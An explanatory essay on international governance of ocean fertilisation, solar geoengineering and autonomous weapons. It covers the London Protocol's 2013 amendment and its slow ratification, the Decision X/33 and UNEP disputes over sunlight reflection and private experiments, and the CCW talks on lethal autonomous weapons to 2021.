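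Scientists most doubt that much of the carbon sinks, because animals and bacteria consume much of a plankton bloom near the surface and release the carbon again. In thirteen experiments between 1993 and 2009, oceanographers added iron to the open sea and usually got a bloom, but they struggled to show that much carbon had sunk. Fertilisation can also cause harmful algal blooms or use up the oxygen in deeper water.

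In 2007 an American company, Planktos, planned to spread up to 100 tonnes of iron over about 10,000 square kilometres of ocean west of the Galápagos Islands and sell carbon credits for the result. US officials told other governments that the company intended to use a ship without a US flag, so US dumping law would not apply. An Australian company wanted to add urea, a nitrogen fertiliser, to the Sulu Sea near the Philippines. Both plans would have given companies a reason to fertilise as much water as possible before anyone knew whether fertilisation worked. Planktos ran out of money and gave up in early 2008, but by then several treaty bodies had taken up the issue, according to legal scholar Romany Webb's *International Governance of mCDR* on Climate Law Blog.

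### From a resolution to an amendment

Most of the work took place under the London Convention of 1972 and the London Protocol of 1996, which is meant to replace it. The Convention bans the dumping of certain listed wastes and requires permits for the rest. The Protocol bans all dumping except of wastes on a short list. Their parties meet together every year at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN shipping agency. The United States has joined the Convention but not the Protocol.

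It was unclear whether fertilisation counted as dumping. Both treaties define dumping as deliberate disposal, and they exempt material placed in the sea for a purpose other than disposal, provided the placement does not conflict with the treaty's aims. A company could argue that it was using its iron, not disposing of it.

The parties dealt with this in a 2008 resolution, agreeing that legitimate scientific research could count as placement and go ahead. All other fertilisation conflicted with the treaties' aims, so governments should treat it as dumping and not allow it. The resolution was not binding, which puts it at stage 1. But it was an interpretation of a binding text, so a government that accepted it would have had good legal grounds for refusing a permit.

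In 2010 the parties adopted an assessment framework for deciding what counts as research. Officials first check whether a proposal has proper scientific features, such as a clear question and peer review. If it does, they assess the site, the likely effects and the monitoring plan. They approve the proposal only under conditions that minimize environmental disturbance.

The resolution did not stop a company owned by a village in western Canada from putting more than 100 tonnes of iron compounds into the Pacific in July 2012. The company hoped to revive salmon stocks and sell carbon credits, and its adviser was Russ George, who had run Planktos. News of the dumping caused an outcry that October, and the parties expressed grave concern. The dumping was a modest focusing event because nobody could point to lasting damage, but it showed that a company could ignore a non-binding resolution. Australia,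 Nigeria and South Korea then proposed an amendment to the Protocol, and the parties adopted it on 18 October 2013, which put the case at stage 2.

### The list and the research exemption

IMO's *Resolution LP.4(8)* (2013) contains the amendment, which adds article 6bis and annexes 4 and 5. The article forbids states to let anyone place matter in the sea from ships, aircraft, platforms or other structures for marine geoengineering activities listed in annex 4, unless the listing allows permits for them. Annex 4 lists only ocean fertilisation and allows permits only for legitimate scientific research. Annex 5 sets out how to assess permit applications.

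Suppose a university and a company each ask a state bound by the amendment for permission to spread ten tonnes of iron from a ship. Annex 4 lists fertilisation, so officials apply the research test. The university wants to measure how much carbon sinks and will publish the results, so its application goes on to the environmental assessment. The company's application fails before that stage, however small the environmental risk, because the company plans to sell credits for the carbon and annex 5 rules out financial gain arising directly from the experiment. A third applicant wants to spread crushed rock to make seawater more alkaline so that it can absorb more carbon dioxide. Annex 4 does not list this, so the amendment does not restrict it, although the ordinary dumping rules might.

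The amendment restricts only the techniques listed in annex 4, so IMO's *Marine geoengineering* is misleading when it describes the annex as a "positive list" of permitted methods.

The design addresses one of Parson's objections to rules that rely on a broad name. The Protocol's definition of marine geoengineering covers almost any deliberate manipulation of natural processes at sea that could do harm. But the new controls apply to a technique only when the parties add it to the list, so they can consider each one separately as evidence comes in.

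### The ratification arithmetic

The amendment enters into force 60 days after two-thirds of the Protocol's parties (37 of 55) have accepted it, and then only for those that have accepted it. The United Kingdom was the first to accept, in 2016 (Maritime Professional, *UK First to Accept Marine Geoengineering Amendments*, 2016). By January 2025, only Estonia, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway had followed.

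Australia, Croatia and Denmark brought the total to nine by the October 2025 meeting, according to Dixon's *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025* (2025). Tim Dixon, who works for IEAGHG, a research programme on carbon capture, attended as an observer. The total is still nine in the *Feeder Report 2026* (2026) from OSPAR, the body through which European governments protect the north-east Atlantic.

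| Date | Accepted | Still needed | Years since adoption | Years to go at the average pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 6 | 31 | 11¼ | 58 |
| October 2025 | 9 | 28 | 12 | 37 |
| October 2026, if still nine | 9 | 28 | 13 | 40 |

These projections are rough because they are based on very few acceptances. If three states accepted the amendment every year, as three did in 2025, it would be in force in a little over nine years.

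The number of acceptances required has also risen. The Protocol had 43 parties when they adopted the amendment (PortNews, 2013), so 29 acceptances would have been enough. Twelve more states have since joined, raising the requirement to 37. After thirteen years and nine acceptances, the amendment needs 28 more, only one fewer than at the start. In 2025 the parties drew up a plan to increase ratifications of both the Protocol and the amendment. Every three states that join the Protocol raise the requirement by two, so new members will make the amendment harder to bring into force unless they accept it when they join.

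Most governments have had little reason to hurry, because commercial fertilisation faded after 2008 and the resolution already discouraged it. Some have nevertheless written the rules into their own law. According to OSPAR, Germany prohibits all marine geoengineering except fertilisation research, and is revising its law to allow research on other techniques. The Netherlands implemented the amendment through a 2018 act. Those countries are therefore at stage 3 or beyond, while the amendment has stalled at stage 2.

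### Why an annex moves faster than an article

The parties have changed the same treaty much faster at other times. In 2006 Australia and several European countries wanted to allow captured carbon dioxide to be stored beneath the seabed. The Protocol permits dumping only of the wastes listed in its annex 1, so the parties added carbon dioxide to the list. They adopted the change on 2 November 2006, and it entered into force on 10 February 2007.

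Article 6 remained a second obstacle. It forbids states to export waste for dumping at sea, so a country without suitable rock under its own waters could not send its carbon dioxide to Norway. In October 2009 the parties amended the article to allow such exports. Only seven states had accepted the amendment by 2021 (Dixon, *CCS in the 2021 London Convention Meeting, LC43*, 2021). Japan became the sixteenth in December 2025 (Dutch Treaty Database, *Amendment to Article 6 of the 1996 Protocol*).

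The Protocol's rules on amendments explain the difference. Under article 22, two-thirds of the parties voting can change an existing annex. The change takes effect after 100 days, except for parties that have declared by then that they cannot accept it. Under article 21, a change to an article takes effect only after two-thirds of all the parties have deposited formal acceptances, which usually requires action by a ministry or parliament. A government that does nothing is therefore bound by a change to an annex but holds up a change to an article.

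| Change | Part of the Protocol | Adopted | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow carbon dioxide storage under the seabed | Annex 1 | November 2006 | In force since February 2007 |
| Allow export of carbon dioxide for storage | Article 6 | October 2009 | 16 of 37 acceptances |
| Restrict ocean fertilisation | New article 6bis and annexes 4 and 5 | October 2013 | 9 of 37 acceptances |
| Stop the dumping of sewage sludge | Annex 1 | October 2022 | In force since January 2023 |

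IMO's *44th Consultative Meeting of Contracting Parties to the London Convention* describes the sewage sludge change, which took the fast route even though it was a restriction. This counts against the explanation that the storage change was quick because it gave industry something it wanted. But the sludge restriction was easy to adopt, since few countries still dumped sludge.

The drafters of the 2013 amendment could not easily have used the annex route. Annex 1 covers dumping, and they needed a new article to control placement for purposes other than dumping. Under article 22, new annexes also go through the slow procedure and cannot take effect until any related article is in force. If the amendment ever enters into force, though, the parties could add techniques to annex 4 in 100 days.

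Industry's interest still helped the export amendment. In 2019, when companies were ready to ship carbon dioxide across borders, the parties let states apply it provisionally, before it was in force. Norway began doing so in June 2020, and thirteen states had done so by January 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. By late 2025 they had concluded ten bilateral agreements, and Norway's Northern Lights storage project was operating.

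In 2023 a working group also considered provisional application for geoengineering, but the London Convention's *Draft background paper on provisional application of the 2013 LP amendment* recorded that members needed more discussion to reach consensus. Provisional application would probably help less with geoengineering than with carbon dioxide export and storage, which needs only two willing governments. A restriction on fertilising the high seas has to bind the governments that would otherwise let their ships do it, and those governments are the least likely to accept it voluntarily.

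### Commercial carbon removal

While the amendment was pending, companies moved on to techniques it does not list. The number of start-ups that want to use the sea to remove carbon dioxide roughly doubled between 2015 and 2020 and again by 2025, to more than fifty, according to a German Environment Agency study that OSPAR cites. Most now want to make seawater more alkaline or to grow seaweed and sink it. One company has a 49-year lease on 500 square kilometres of sea off Antigua to test robots that sink seaweed. No company operates on a large scale yet, but several sell carbon credits in advance to pay for their trials.

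Some of this activity may fall outside the amendment whatever the parties add to the list. In Cornwall, in south-west England, Planetary Technologies used a local wastewater system to test alkaline material. Article 6bis covers placement from ships, aircraft, platforms and structures at sea, so it probably does not cover a pipe that runs out from land. Local opposition had more effect. The company withdrew its plan for a second trial after the public raised concerns.

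In 2023 the parties identified four techniques that could do widespread, long-lasting or severe harm. Two remove carbon, by adding alkaline material or by growing and sinking plants, and two would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. The parties declared that anything other than legitimate research "should be deferred", according to IMO's *LC 45 LP 18*. In 2024 they disagreed about how to turn this into a rule. Germany and the Netherlands supported a new resolution, which would again have been soft law. Britain and the United States thought the techniques needed clearer definitions first. Britain also opposed adding the techniques to the 2013 amendment, because changing a text not yet in force would cause confusion and might discourage states considering ratification. Finland objected to replacing the amendment, since states that had already accepted it would have to start again. The parties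 settled on a statement promising more analysis.

The parties made more detailed plans in October 2025 but added no binding rule. IMO's *Statement on Marine Geoengineering* acknowledges that private companies' activities could cause harm, and commits the parties to try to draft a resolution on how the treaties apply. It also asks working groups to refine the four definitions, identify options for listing the techniques, and agree on what the ban on financial gain in annex 5 means. The legal group had until the October 2026 meeting to report.

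Financial gain is the hardest question for the new industry. Germany argued in 2024 that commercial deployment was not justifiable while the techniques were so immature. The US government's research strategy, published the same month, called private money important and noted that companies raise it by promising investors future credits. If the parties read annex 5 strictly, a company that sells credits from a trial cannot be doing research, and governments would have to replace much of the private money. A loose reading would let companies call early deployment research. Annex 5's wording made sense in 2013, when the parties had Planktos in mind and few governments expected to need carbon removal. Webb (2026), in *New National Academies of Sciences' Report on Marine Carbon Dioxide Removal*, cites UN forecasts that warming will probably pass 1.5°C within a decade, which strengthens the case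 for removal alongside rapid cuts in emissions.

Webb therefore wants rules that help useful projects and stop harmful ones, and sees the 2024 statement's mention of potential benefits as progress. The US National Academies also called for stronger governance and more research in September 2026, according to Columbia Climate School's *New Report* (2026). Campaigners in the HOME Alliance (2026) want governments to uphold a 2010 decision under the biodiversity convention, which they regard as a moratorium, and to keep ocean carbon credits out of the Paris Agreement's carbon market. Excluding the credits would remove much of the commercial incentive without waiting for 28 more ratifications. In October 2026 the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Marine Carbon Dioxide Removal Policy* (2026) proposed a new authority under the UN law of the sea convention. It could be better at weighing benefits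 against harms, but governments would have to negotiate and ratify its powers too.

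## Solar geoengineering, 2009–2026

Governments could apply their dumping treaties to ocean fertilisation, but they had no comparable treaty for reflecting sunlight. Since 2009, scientists have written several sets of principles for solar geoengineering, and governments have adopted a decision, though lawyers disagree about its legal weight. Switzerland has twice proposed an international assessment and withdrawn its draft both times. Research money has grown, and several US states have passed bans.

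The most studied method is stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft would spray fine reflective particles, usually sulphates, about 20 kilometres up to reflect a little sunlight back into space. Large volcanic eruptions have the same effect. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines cooled the planet by about half a degree Celsius for a year or two. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, reports that a planetary programme could start lowering average temperatures within months, but climate models disagree about whether some regions would get more rain or less. The particles would not remove carbon dioxide, so the ocean would go on acidifying. They would also need constant replacement, possibly a million tonnes or more a year for decades, according to Bruggink (2024), in *Emerging Anticipatory Governance of Solar Geoengineering*. If the spraying stopped suddenly, the masked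 warming would return quickly, which researchers call termination shock. Marine cloud brightening, the next most studied method, uses sea-salt spray to whiten low clouds over the ocean.

### Principles without an owner, 2009–2010

Climate scientists mostly avoided the subject from the 1970s until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on the ozone layer, called for research on it. In September 2009 the Royal Society published *Geoengineering the climate*. The society's working group, led by the oceanographer John Shepherd, judged stratospheric particles the most promising way to reflect sunlight, but warned that the side effects were uncertain and that cutting emissions had to come first. The group recommended a British research programme of about £10 million a year, a review of existing treaties and a voluntary code of practice for researchers. Scholars at Oxford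 drafted five principles the same year, including public participation, open publication of results and governance before deployment.

In March 2010 about 170 scientists, lawyers and others met at Asilomar to write guidelines for climate intervention research. They chose the site because biologists had met there in 1975. They endorsed further research and a set of principles much like Oxford's, but no funding agency turned the principles into rules. Unlike NIH in the 1970s, no agency in 2010 had a large programme in the field that it could attach conditions to, and climate scientists had hardly any outdoor experiments to postpone.

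### Decision X/33

In October 2010, in Nagoya, Japan, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, which include nearly every country but not the United States, adopted Decision X/33. One paragraph of the decision covers geoengineering, including any technology that deliberately reduces sunlight on a large scale and may affect biodiversity. Under it, governments should ensure that no such activity takes place until there is an adequate scientific basis for it and they have considered the environmental, social, cultural and economic risks. The paragraph exempts small-scale studies "conducted in a controlled setting" if researchers need specific data and assess the environmental effects beforehand. *Towards a Non-Use Regime on Solar Geoengineering* (Gupta, Biermann and colleagues, 2024) calls the decision far-reaching.

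Campaigners call the decision a moratorium. Hassan (2024), in *Reflecting on Solar Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, writes only that it "discourages" large-scale geoengineering. The text supports both readings. The paragraph uses the strong verb "ensure", but the sentence introducing it only invites governments to consider the guidance, "according to national circumstances and priorities". Decisions by the convention's parties do not normally create legal obligations, and no official body is responsible for ruling on whether the conditions have been met. Lawyers also disagree about the research exemption, because a "controlled setting" could mean a laboratory or a small, monitored release in the open air.

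The political case for treating Decision X/33 as a moratorium is stronger. Governments adopted it by consensus, and it refers to the convention's article on impact assessment, which binds them. In 2024 they reaffirmed the decision and urged one another to implement it, as ETC Group's *CBD reinforces geoengineering moratorium* (2024) records. But urging governments to implement an invitation does not make it an obligation, so the decision remains at stage 1.

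Some binding law applies anyway. A 1977 treaty, in force since 1978, prohibits the hostile use of environmental modification with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects. Customary law also requires states to prevent significant harm to other states' environments, a duty the International Court of Justice reaffirmed in July 2025. A country that suffered a drought after its neighbour began spraying could rely on that duty, but it would have to prove that the spraying caused the drought. That would be very hard because climate models differ on regional rainfall.

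### Two drafts at the Environment Assembly

All UN member states belong to the UN Environment Assembly, which directs the work of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and usually decides by consensus. In March 2019 Switzerland and about ten other countries proposed that UNEP assess geoengineering technologies, including their risks and possible governance. Their proposal covered both carbon removal and solar geoengineering.

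The United States and Saudi Arabia opposed the proposed assessment by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). The United States argued that any assessment belonged with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, which has a narrower scientific remit than UNEP. McLaren and Corry write in *The global conversation about solar geoengineering just changed* that supporters blamed the proposal's failure on the European Union's demand for language on precaution and on the decision to cover carbon removal and solar geoengineering in one text. UNEP then commissioned an expert review on its own initiative and published it as *One Atmosphere* (2023).

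Switzerland tried again in Nairobi in February 2024, this time leaving out carbon removal. Kerry, Gupta and Hughes write that the draft at first called for an expert group on the benefits and risks of solar geoengineering. That was a smaller request than in 2019, but in August 2023 the African Ministerial Conference on the Environment had called for "a global governance mechanism for non-use" of the technology.

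In *A paradigm shift?*, Biermann and Gupta describe three groups of countries in the 2024 talks. Both helped start the campaign for a non-use agreement, but McLaren and Corry give a similar account.

| | African group | United States and Saudi Arabia | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to assess | Risks only | Potential benefits as well as risks | A broad range of effects |
| Which expertise | Science, ethics, law, security and Indigenous knowledge | Natural science | A wide range, with governments involved |
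| Where | A UN information repository instead of an expert report | The World Climate Research Programme, a scientific body | An intergovernmental process |
| What else the text should contain | The ministers' call for non-use | Nothing on global regulation, ethics or human rights | The precautionary principle |

In 2019 the argument was mostly between the United States and the EU. In 2024 African countries, led by Djibouti, became the main opponents of the American position, with support from Colombia, Fiji, Mexico, Pakistan and Vanuatu, among others. This changed what a compromise would have to contain. The EU and Switzerland could have accepted a fairly neutral report, but many African diplomats thought that a neutral report, with a section on benefits, would help make the technology respectable. They wanted the resolution to acknowledge the call for non-use, which the United States would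 not accept. Brazil proposed funding for research in developing countries and won some support from them, but the United States and the African group both opposed it, for different reasons.

After ten days the draft had shrunk to a proposal to explore whether to set up a repository of existing information. Delegates still disagreed about who would contribute to it and what it would cover, and Switzerland withdrew the text.

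McLaren and Corry suggest that the United States wanted to keep its freedom of action, and one delegate told them that the country believed it had a technological lead. These motives are plausible but hard to confirm. The United States' stated reason was that policy should wait for science, and it had taken a similar position in 2019 under a president with very different views on climate change.

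Nobody submitted a resolution at the next assembly, in December 2025. According to *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (December'2025)* (Geoengineering News, 2025), African governments instead began talks on the sidelines among interested countries about a non-use agreement.

### Non-use, governed research and "science first"

Academics proposed the non-use agreement in an open letter in 2022. More than 600 academics and about 2,000 civil society organisations have since backed it. VanDeveer, Biermann and colleagues describe it in *Three Pathways to Nonuse Agreement(s) on Solar Geoengineering* as a promise by governments not to develop or deploy the technology, fund its development, permit outdoor experiments, grant patents on it or promote it in international institutions. Ordinary climate science would continue. Supporters' central argument is political. They say the technology would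 need fair global control for generations, which the present international system cannot provide. They also argue that more research would not help. In the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026), the ecologist Wolfgang Cramer says that only full-scale deployment could show what the technology would do to the climate and ecosystems.

Supporters answer the objection that powerful states would refuse to join by citing the 1997 landmine treaty, which campaigners and a small group of governments achieved without the United States. The country never joined, but its landmine policy became more restrictive over time. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because each country that gives up landmines lays fewer of them whatever others do, while one country spraying particles would change the climate of every country that had promised not to. Five European states also gave notice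 in 2025 that they would leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia. Verification looks more promising. According to Geoengineering News (2026), in *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (May'2026)*, Smith and colleagues found that others would probably detect any secret programme large enough to affect the climate, because they could track its aircraft and see its plumes by satellite.

Advocates of governed research want experiments to continue under rules on transparency, independent review and public participation. Talati (2025), in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*, argues that small outdoor releases can test how particles behave and reveal what might not work. A typical proposal would release about a kilogram of material, far less than an aircraft emits in one flight. If scientists cannot do this work openly, she expects companies or armed forces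 to do it in secret. A British public dialogue, in which 52 people spent more than 17 hours on the subject, found support for further research, especially computer modelling, and clear concern about deployment.

Cramer and Talati are partly answering different questions. A balloon experiment can measure how a particle reacts with ozone, but it cannot show what releasing a million tonnes a year would do to the monsoon. They therefore disagree about whether such limited results are worth having if the money, patents and careers that come with them make deployment more likely. Supporters of non-use think this pressure toward deployment is the main danger. Talati thinks governance can manage it, although she acknowledges that no UN agency or other international body is able or willing to govern the research.

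At both assemblies, the United States took a "science first" position, under which scientists would establish what the technology does before governments discussed rules. This has some merit, because governments could otherwise spend years regulating methods that turn out not to work. The IPCC also has more scientific authority than an improvised expert group. But many developing countries objected to the order. If scientific bodies report first, using mainly climate models, questions about who would control the technology come up only after researchers have shown that it could work. Collingridge's dilemma applies too, since a large research programme would by then have supporters and budgets to defend.

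### Experiments without agreed rules

Without international rules, each outdoor project has depended on its funder and on the people living nearby. In 2012 British researchers cancelled an equipment test that would have pumped water up a one-kilometre hose to a balloon, with no effect on the climate. They cited the lack of governance and a dispute over a patent application.

Harvard researchers proposed a more ambitious project in 2014, the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment. A balloon would release a few kilograms of calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk, and instruments would measure the chemical changes in the surrounding air. In 2019 Harvard set up an independent advisory committee that included Talati. In 2021 the team planned to test the balloon platform in northern Sweden without releasing any particles. Leaders of the Sami, the Indigenous people of the region,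 objected strongly, the committee advised against going ahead, and the team called off the flight. Harvard ended the project in March 2024 without releasing anything.

In 2024, University of Washington researchers sprayed sea salt from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier at Alameda, California, in a cloud-brightening experiment. They had checked that this was legal, but began engaging the public only after the work had started and the press had reported it. The city council stopped the experiment, even though independent studies found no harm to health or the environment.

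| Project | Money | Outside oversight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard balloon | University and donors | Advisory committee from 2019 | Cancelled in 2024, nothing released |
| Alameda sea-salt spray | University and a non-profit | None arranged in advance | Stopped by the city in 2024 |
| ARIA programme | British government | Independent committee | 22 projects funded, five with outdoor experiments |
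| Stardust | Investors | None by late 2025 | Equipment tested outdoors since 2024 |
| Make Sunsets | Investors and sales of credits | None | More than 200 balloons launched by November 2025 |

The Harvard and Alameda projects both ended, though only Harvard's was open, so openness does not explain these results. Both had hosts who could refuse and had little to gain from agreeing. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body set up in 2023, announced its £57 million programme in 2025. The programme had public money and an oversight committee, on which Talati sits, before the experiments began. Some of its projects also avoid the main objection. *Geoengineering the stratosphere* (Chalmin, 2026), an article for a campaign group that opposes the technology, reports that a £5.5 million Cambridge project will expose candidate particles to the stratosphere on balloons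 and aircraft without releasing them.

Stardust Solutions, a US-Israeli company founded in 2023, did not ask for public agreement. In October 2025 it raised $60 million, the largest funding round yet for a solar geoengineering company, which brought its total to $75 million. It intends to sell its technology to governments (Young (2026), in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*) and planned to start releasing particles from aircraft in 2026. Talati complained in December 2025 that the company had published no peer-reviewed research and accepted no outside oversight. In April 2026 the company issued a voluntary code of conduct that it had written itself, and in May it disclosed that its particles were made of silica, some with a core of calcium carbonate. The company is at stage 1 under this code, which it can change at any time.

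Make Sunsets, a much smaller American company, releases balloons filled with hydrogen and sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits". After it launched some from Mexico in 2022 without permission, the Mexican government said it would ban such experiments, and the company moved its launches to the United States. The EPA asked the company for information in April 2025 to decide whether the Clean Air Act applied, and was still reviewing the reply in February 2026.

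Chalmin estimates that funding for solar geoengineering research almost tripled in 2025 and attributes the vast majority of the increase to public money. Her own figures, which add up to about €127 million, suggest a more even split, with two British public agencies supplying about 58 per cent and Stardust's investors about 40 per cent.

### Bans in American states

American state legislatures, rather than international negotiations, produced the strictest binding rules. Tennessee banned the deliberate release of substances into the air to affect temperature, weather or sunlight in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana passed bans in 2025. Legislators in South Carolina and Arizona have considered similar bills. Florida makes a violation a felony and requires airports to report regularly on aircraft equipped for such releases.

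Part of the support for the bans comes from people who believe that the trails behind aircraft are chemicals the authorities spray on purpose. Researchers have debunked this theory, but it gave politicians a large group of voters who think solar geoengineering is already harming them, which the issue otherwise lacks. In Kingdon's terms, the problem stream was full, though the problem was mostly imaginary. The bans also met little organised opposition, because hardly any firms in these states had business to lose.

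These bans are at stage 3, and Florida's reporting duty is at or near stage 4. The bans have little practical reach because they do not stop a company from launching in another state or over the ocean, and particles in the stratosphere spread around the globe within months. The bans also cover cloud seeding, an older practice meant to produce rain, and this is an example of the overreach Parson warned about.

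### New proposals in 2026

In February 2026 the American Geophysical Union and other scientific, policy and civil society organisations launched the Solar Geoengineering Research Governance Platform, which they hope will make oversight more consistent and accountable (AGU (2026)). The platform can offer guidance and a place to disclose experiments, but it cannot compel anyone to use them. Its influence will probably depend on whether funders and journals require participation for grants or publication, as NIH did with its guidelines.

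In April 2026, the Council of the European Union, which represents member governments, called for a moratorium on deployment but not on research (Geoengineering News, 2026, *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (April'2026)*). It also urged governments to apply the precautionary principle and watch geoengineering projects more closely. Europe had been caught between the American and African positions in 2024, and a moratorium on deployment alone partly meets both. McLaren and Corry had argued that such a moratorium might make careful research easier by reducing fears of a rush to use the technology.

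On 12 May UNEP published a working paper concluding that solar geoengineering was not "a viable climate response", though its staff still favoured further research under globally coordinated oversight. SRM360's *UNEP Report on SRM Draws Mixed Reactions From Experts* reports that some researchers thought the paper's title overstated the findings and would discourage science, while supporters of non-use objected to the recommendation for more research. The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *Precaution Means Non-Use* points out that UNEP itself conceded that field experiments could not settle how the global climate would respond.

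India's government policy institute set up a working group in May to study the risks and draft a governance framework, partly because of the country's heatwaves. In October more than 250 people went to a summit in Reykjavik on deliberate climate intervention. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) described the field as still divided over money, governance and deployment. The Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering (DSG), which Talati founded, took part and reported that some participants pushed to move faster with fewer constraints. Few people from the global South attended (DSG's *Big ambitions, bigger questions*).

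### Whether the deadlock is a ban or a licence

The deadlock leaves international law closer to permitting solar geoengineering than prohibiting it. No international rule in force requires a permit for releasing particles into the stratosphere for peaceful purposes, and the general duty to prevent harm is hard to enforce before harm occurs. Stardust could therefore develop its particles for three years without asking an international body for permission.

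For some researchers, though, the lack of rules has worked much like a ban. Universities depend on their reputations and on the consent of host communities, and they had no agreed standard for showing that an experiment was acceptable. Harvard spent ten years trying to release a few kilograms of material, then gave up. Decision X/33 might well have allowed the experiment under its exemption for small studies, but no authority existed to confirm this. A company with private investors does not depend on approval in the same way. The lack of rules has therefore restrained mainly the people most willing to accept them.

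Deployment is not necessarily close. No government is known to have started a programme, and nearly every country that took part in the 2024 talks expressed concern about the technology. For now, the lack of customers probably restrains Stardust more than Decision X/33 does, but a single large government could remove that restraint by placing an order. A moratorium of the kind the EU Council wants would still allow Stardust to run trials, but it would rule out the states that joined as customers.

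## Autonomous weapons talks, 2013–2021

Governments already had an obvious treaty under which to discuss autonomous weapons, which they did not have for solar geoengineering. In 1995 they had used the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to ban blinding lasers before armies adopted them. In November 2013, within a year of the first major campaign report on autonomous weapons, they agreed to discuss these weapons under the CCW. By the end of 2021 they had adopted eleven non-binding principles but still disagreed about whether to negotiate a treaty.

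### What an autonomous weapon is

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The US Department of Defense and Human Rights Watch both used this definition, according to the *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013). Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer, was then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings.

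A drone sent to patrol a valley for an hour and attack any vehicle whose shape and heat match those of a tank is an autonomous weapon, because its operator does not know which vehicle it will hit, or when. If the operator instead picks out a tank on a screen and fires a missile that steers itself to that tank, the weapon is not autonomous, because a person chose the target.

Specialists call a human who decides on each attack "in the loop", and one who does not "out of the loop". A human "on the loop" supervises a machine that chooses its own targets, and can override it. Heyns doubted that the power to override would mean much in practice, because the machine may decide in a fraction of a second, using information the supervisor cannot see.

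International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage they expect. Human Rights Watch (2012) argued that fully autonomous weapons would lack the human qualities that restrain killing, and that it would be hard to hold anyone responsible for the harm they caused. Others thought such weapons could save lives on all sides. The United States later argued in the talks that the weapons could select and hit targets more accurately.

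### How the issue reached the CCW

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, took up the subject in about 2009 (Chesterman, *Architecture Without an Architect*, 2026). The subject reached a wider public on 19 November 2012, when Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity* and called for a pre-emptive ban. Some experts then thought fully autonomous weapons were 20 to 30 years away (Stop Killer Robots, *Losing Humanity*, 2012). Two days after the report, the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapons, which required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

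Advocacy groups formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013. The same month, Heyns asked governments to suspend some work on autonomous weapons and to set up an international panel. Citing Collingridge, he argued that this might be the best time to act, because serious discussion of earlier military revolutions had mostly begun after the weapons appeared. Governments able to build autonomous weapons said they had no plans to use them. Heyns gave this little weight because armies had used aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance before arming them.

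States debated his report at the UN Human Rights Council on 30 May. This was their first discussion of the subject in an international forum, according to *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013) by Article 36, a British campaign group. On 15 November the parties to the CCW agreed to hold a four-day meeting of experts the following May.

*CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots* (Gandenberger, 2013) describes how states agreed on the mandate. The French ambassador chairing the meeting proposed an informal discussion of "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems", which China, India, Israel and the United States supported. Cuba wanted to delete "emerging technologies", but Israel and the United States refused. China suggested adding "existing" technologies. The chair could not accommodate either request, but neither country blocked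 the decision.

The decision was quick, but it committed states only to four days of talks. Military powers also had a reason to prefer the CCW to the Human Rights Council, since any of them could block a decision in the CCW. Austria and Brazil may have expected such blocking. They supported the meeting but insisted that other UN bodies should remain free to act.

### Protocols, mandates and consensus

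The CCW's protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its parties meet every year and hold a larger review conference every five years. They can set up an expert group with a mandate either to discuss a problem or to negotiate a new protocol. A group with a mandate only to discuss cannot draft a treaty, so delegates spent much of the following years arguing over the wording of mandates.

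The parties decide by consensus, which means that a decision passes if no party objects. A party can let a text pass without being enthusiastic about it, as Cuba and China did in 2013 with one they had tried to change. Disarmament Insight (2011), a blog on disarmament diplomacy, notes that the word "consensus" appears in neither the relevant treaty provision nor the rules of procedure. The treaty requires states to adopt new protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", which they had adopted by consensus.

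The parties' mandate for the expert group on autonomous weapons required it to "conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus", according to the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). A single government could therefore strike a sentence from a report as well as block a treaty. Agreement is still possible under this rule, but others have to persuade or embarrass a determined objector into giving way, as politicians and campaigners did with the United States over lasers.

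### From informal meetings to eleven principles

The first informal meeting ran from 13 to 16 May 2014. Many delegations thought "meaningful human control" could be a useful standard for judging autonomy, while others wanted to study it further. The chair's report listed a ban as one of four ways forward, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks. Further informal meetings followed in 2015 and 2016. In December 2016 the Fifth Review Conference turned them into a formal Group of Governmental Experts, open to every party. Its mandate was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations".

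The group seldom met. The parties planned ten days of meetings for 2017, but only five took place. The following summary is based on the session dates in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* and the yearly accounts from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

| Year | Formal meeting days | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | Agreed report stating that humanitarian law applies to all weapons |
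| 2018 | 10 | Ten "possible" guiding principles |
| 2019 | 7 | Eleven guiding principles |
| 2020 | 5 | No agreed report on the substance |
| 2021 | 20 | A few agreed paragraphs, with the chair's own summary attached |

The total, about 47 days over five years, includes a year that the Covid-19 pandemic disrupted.

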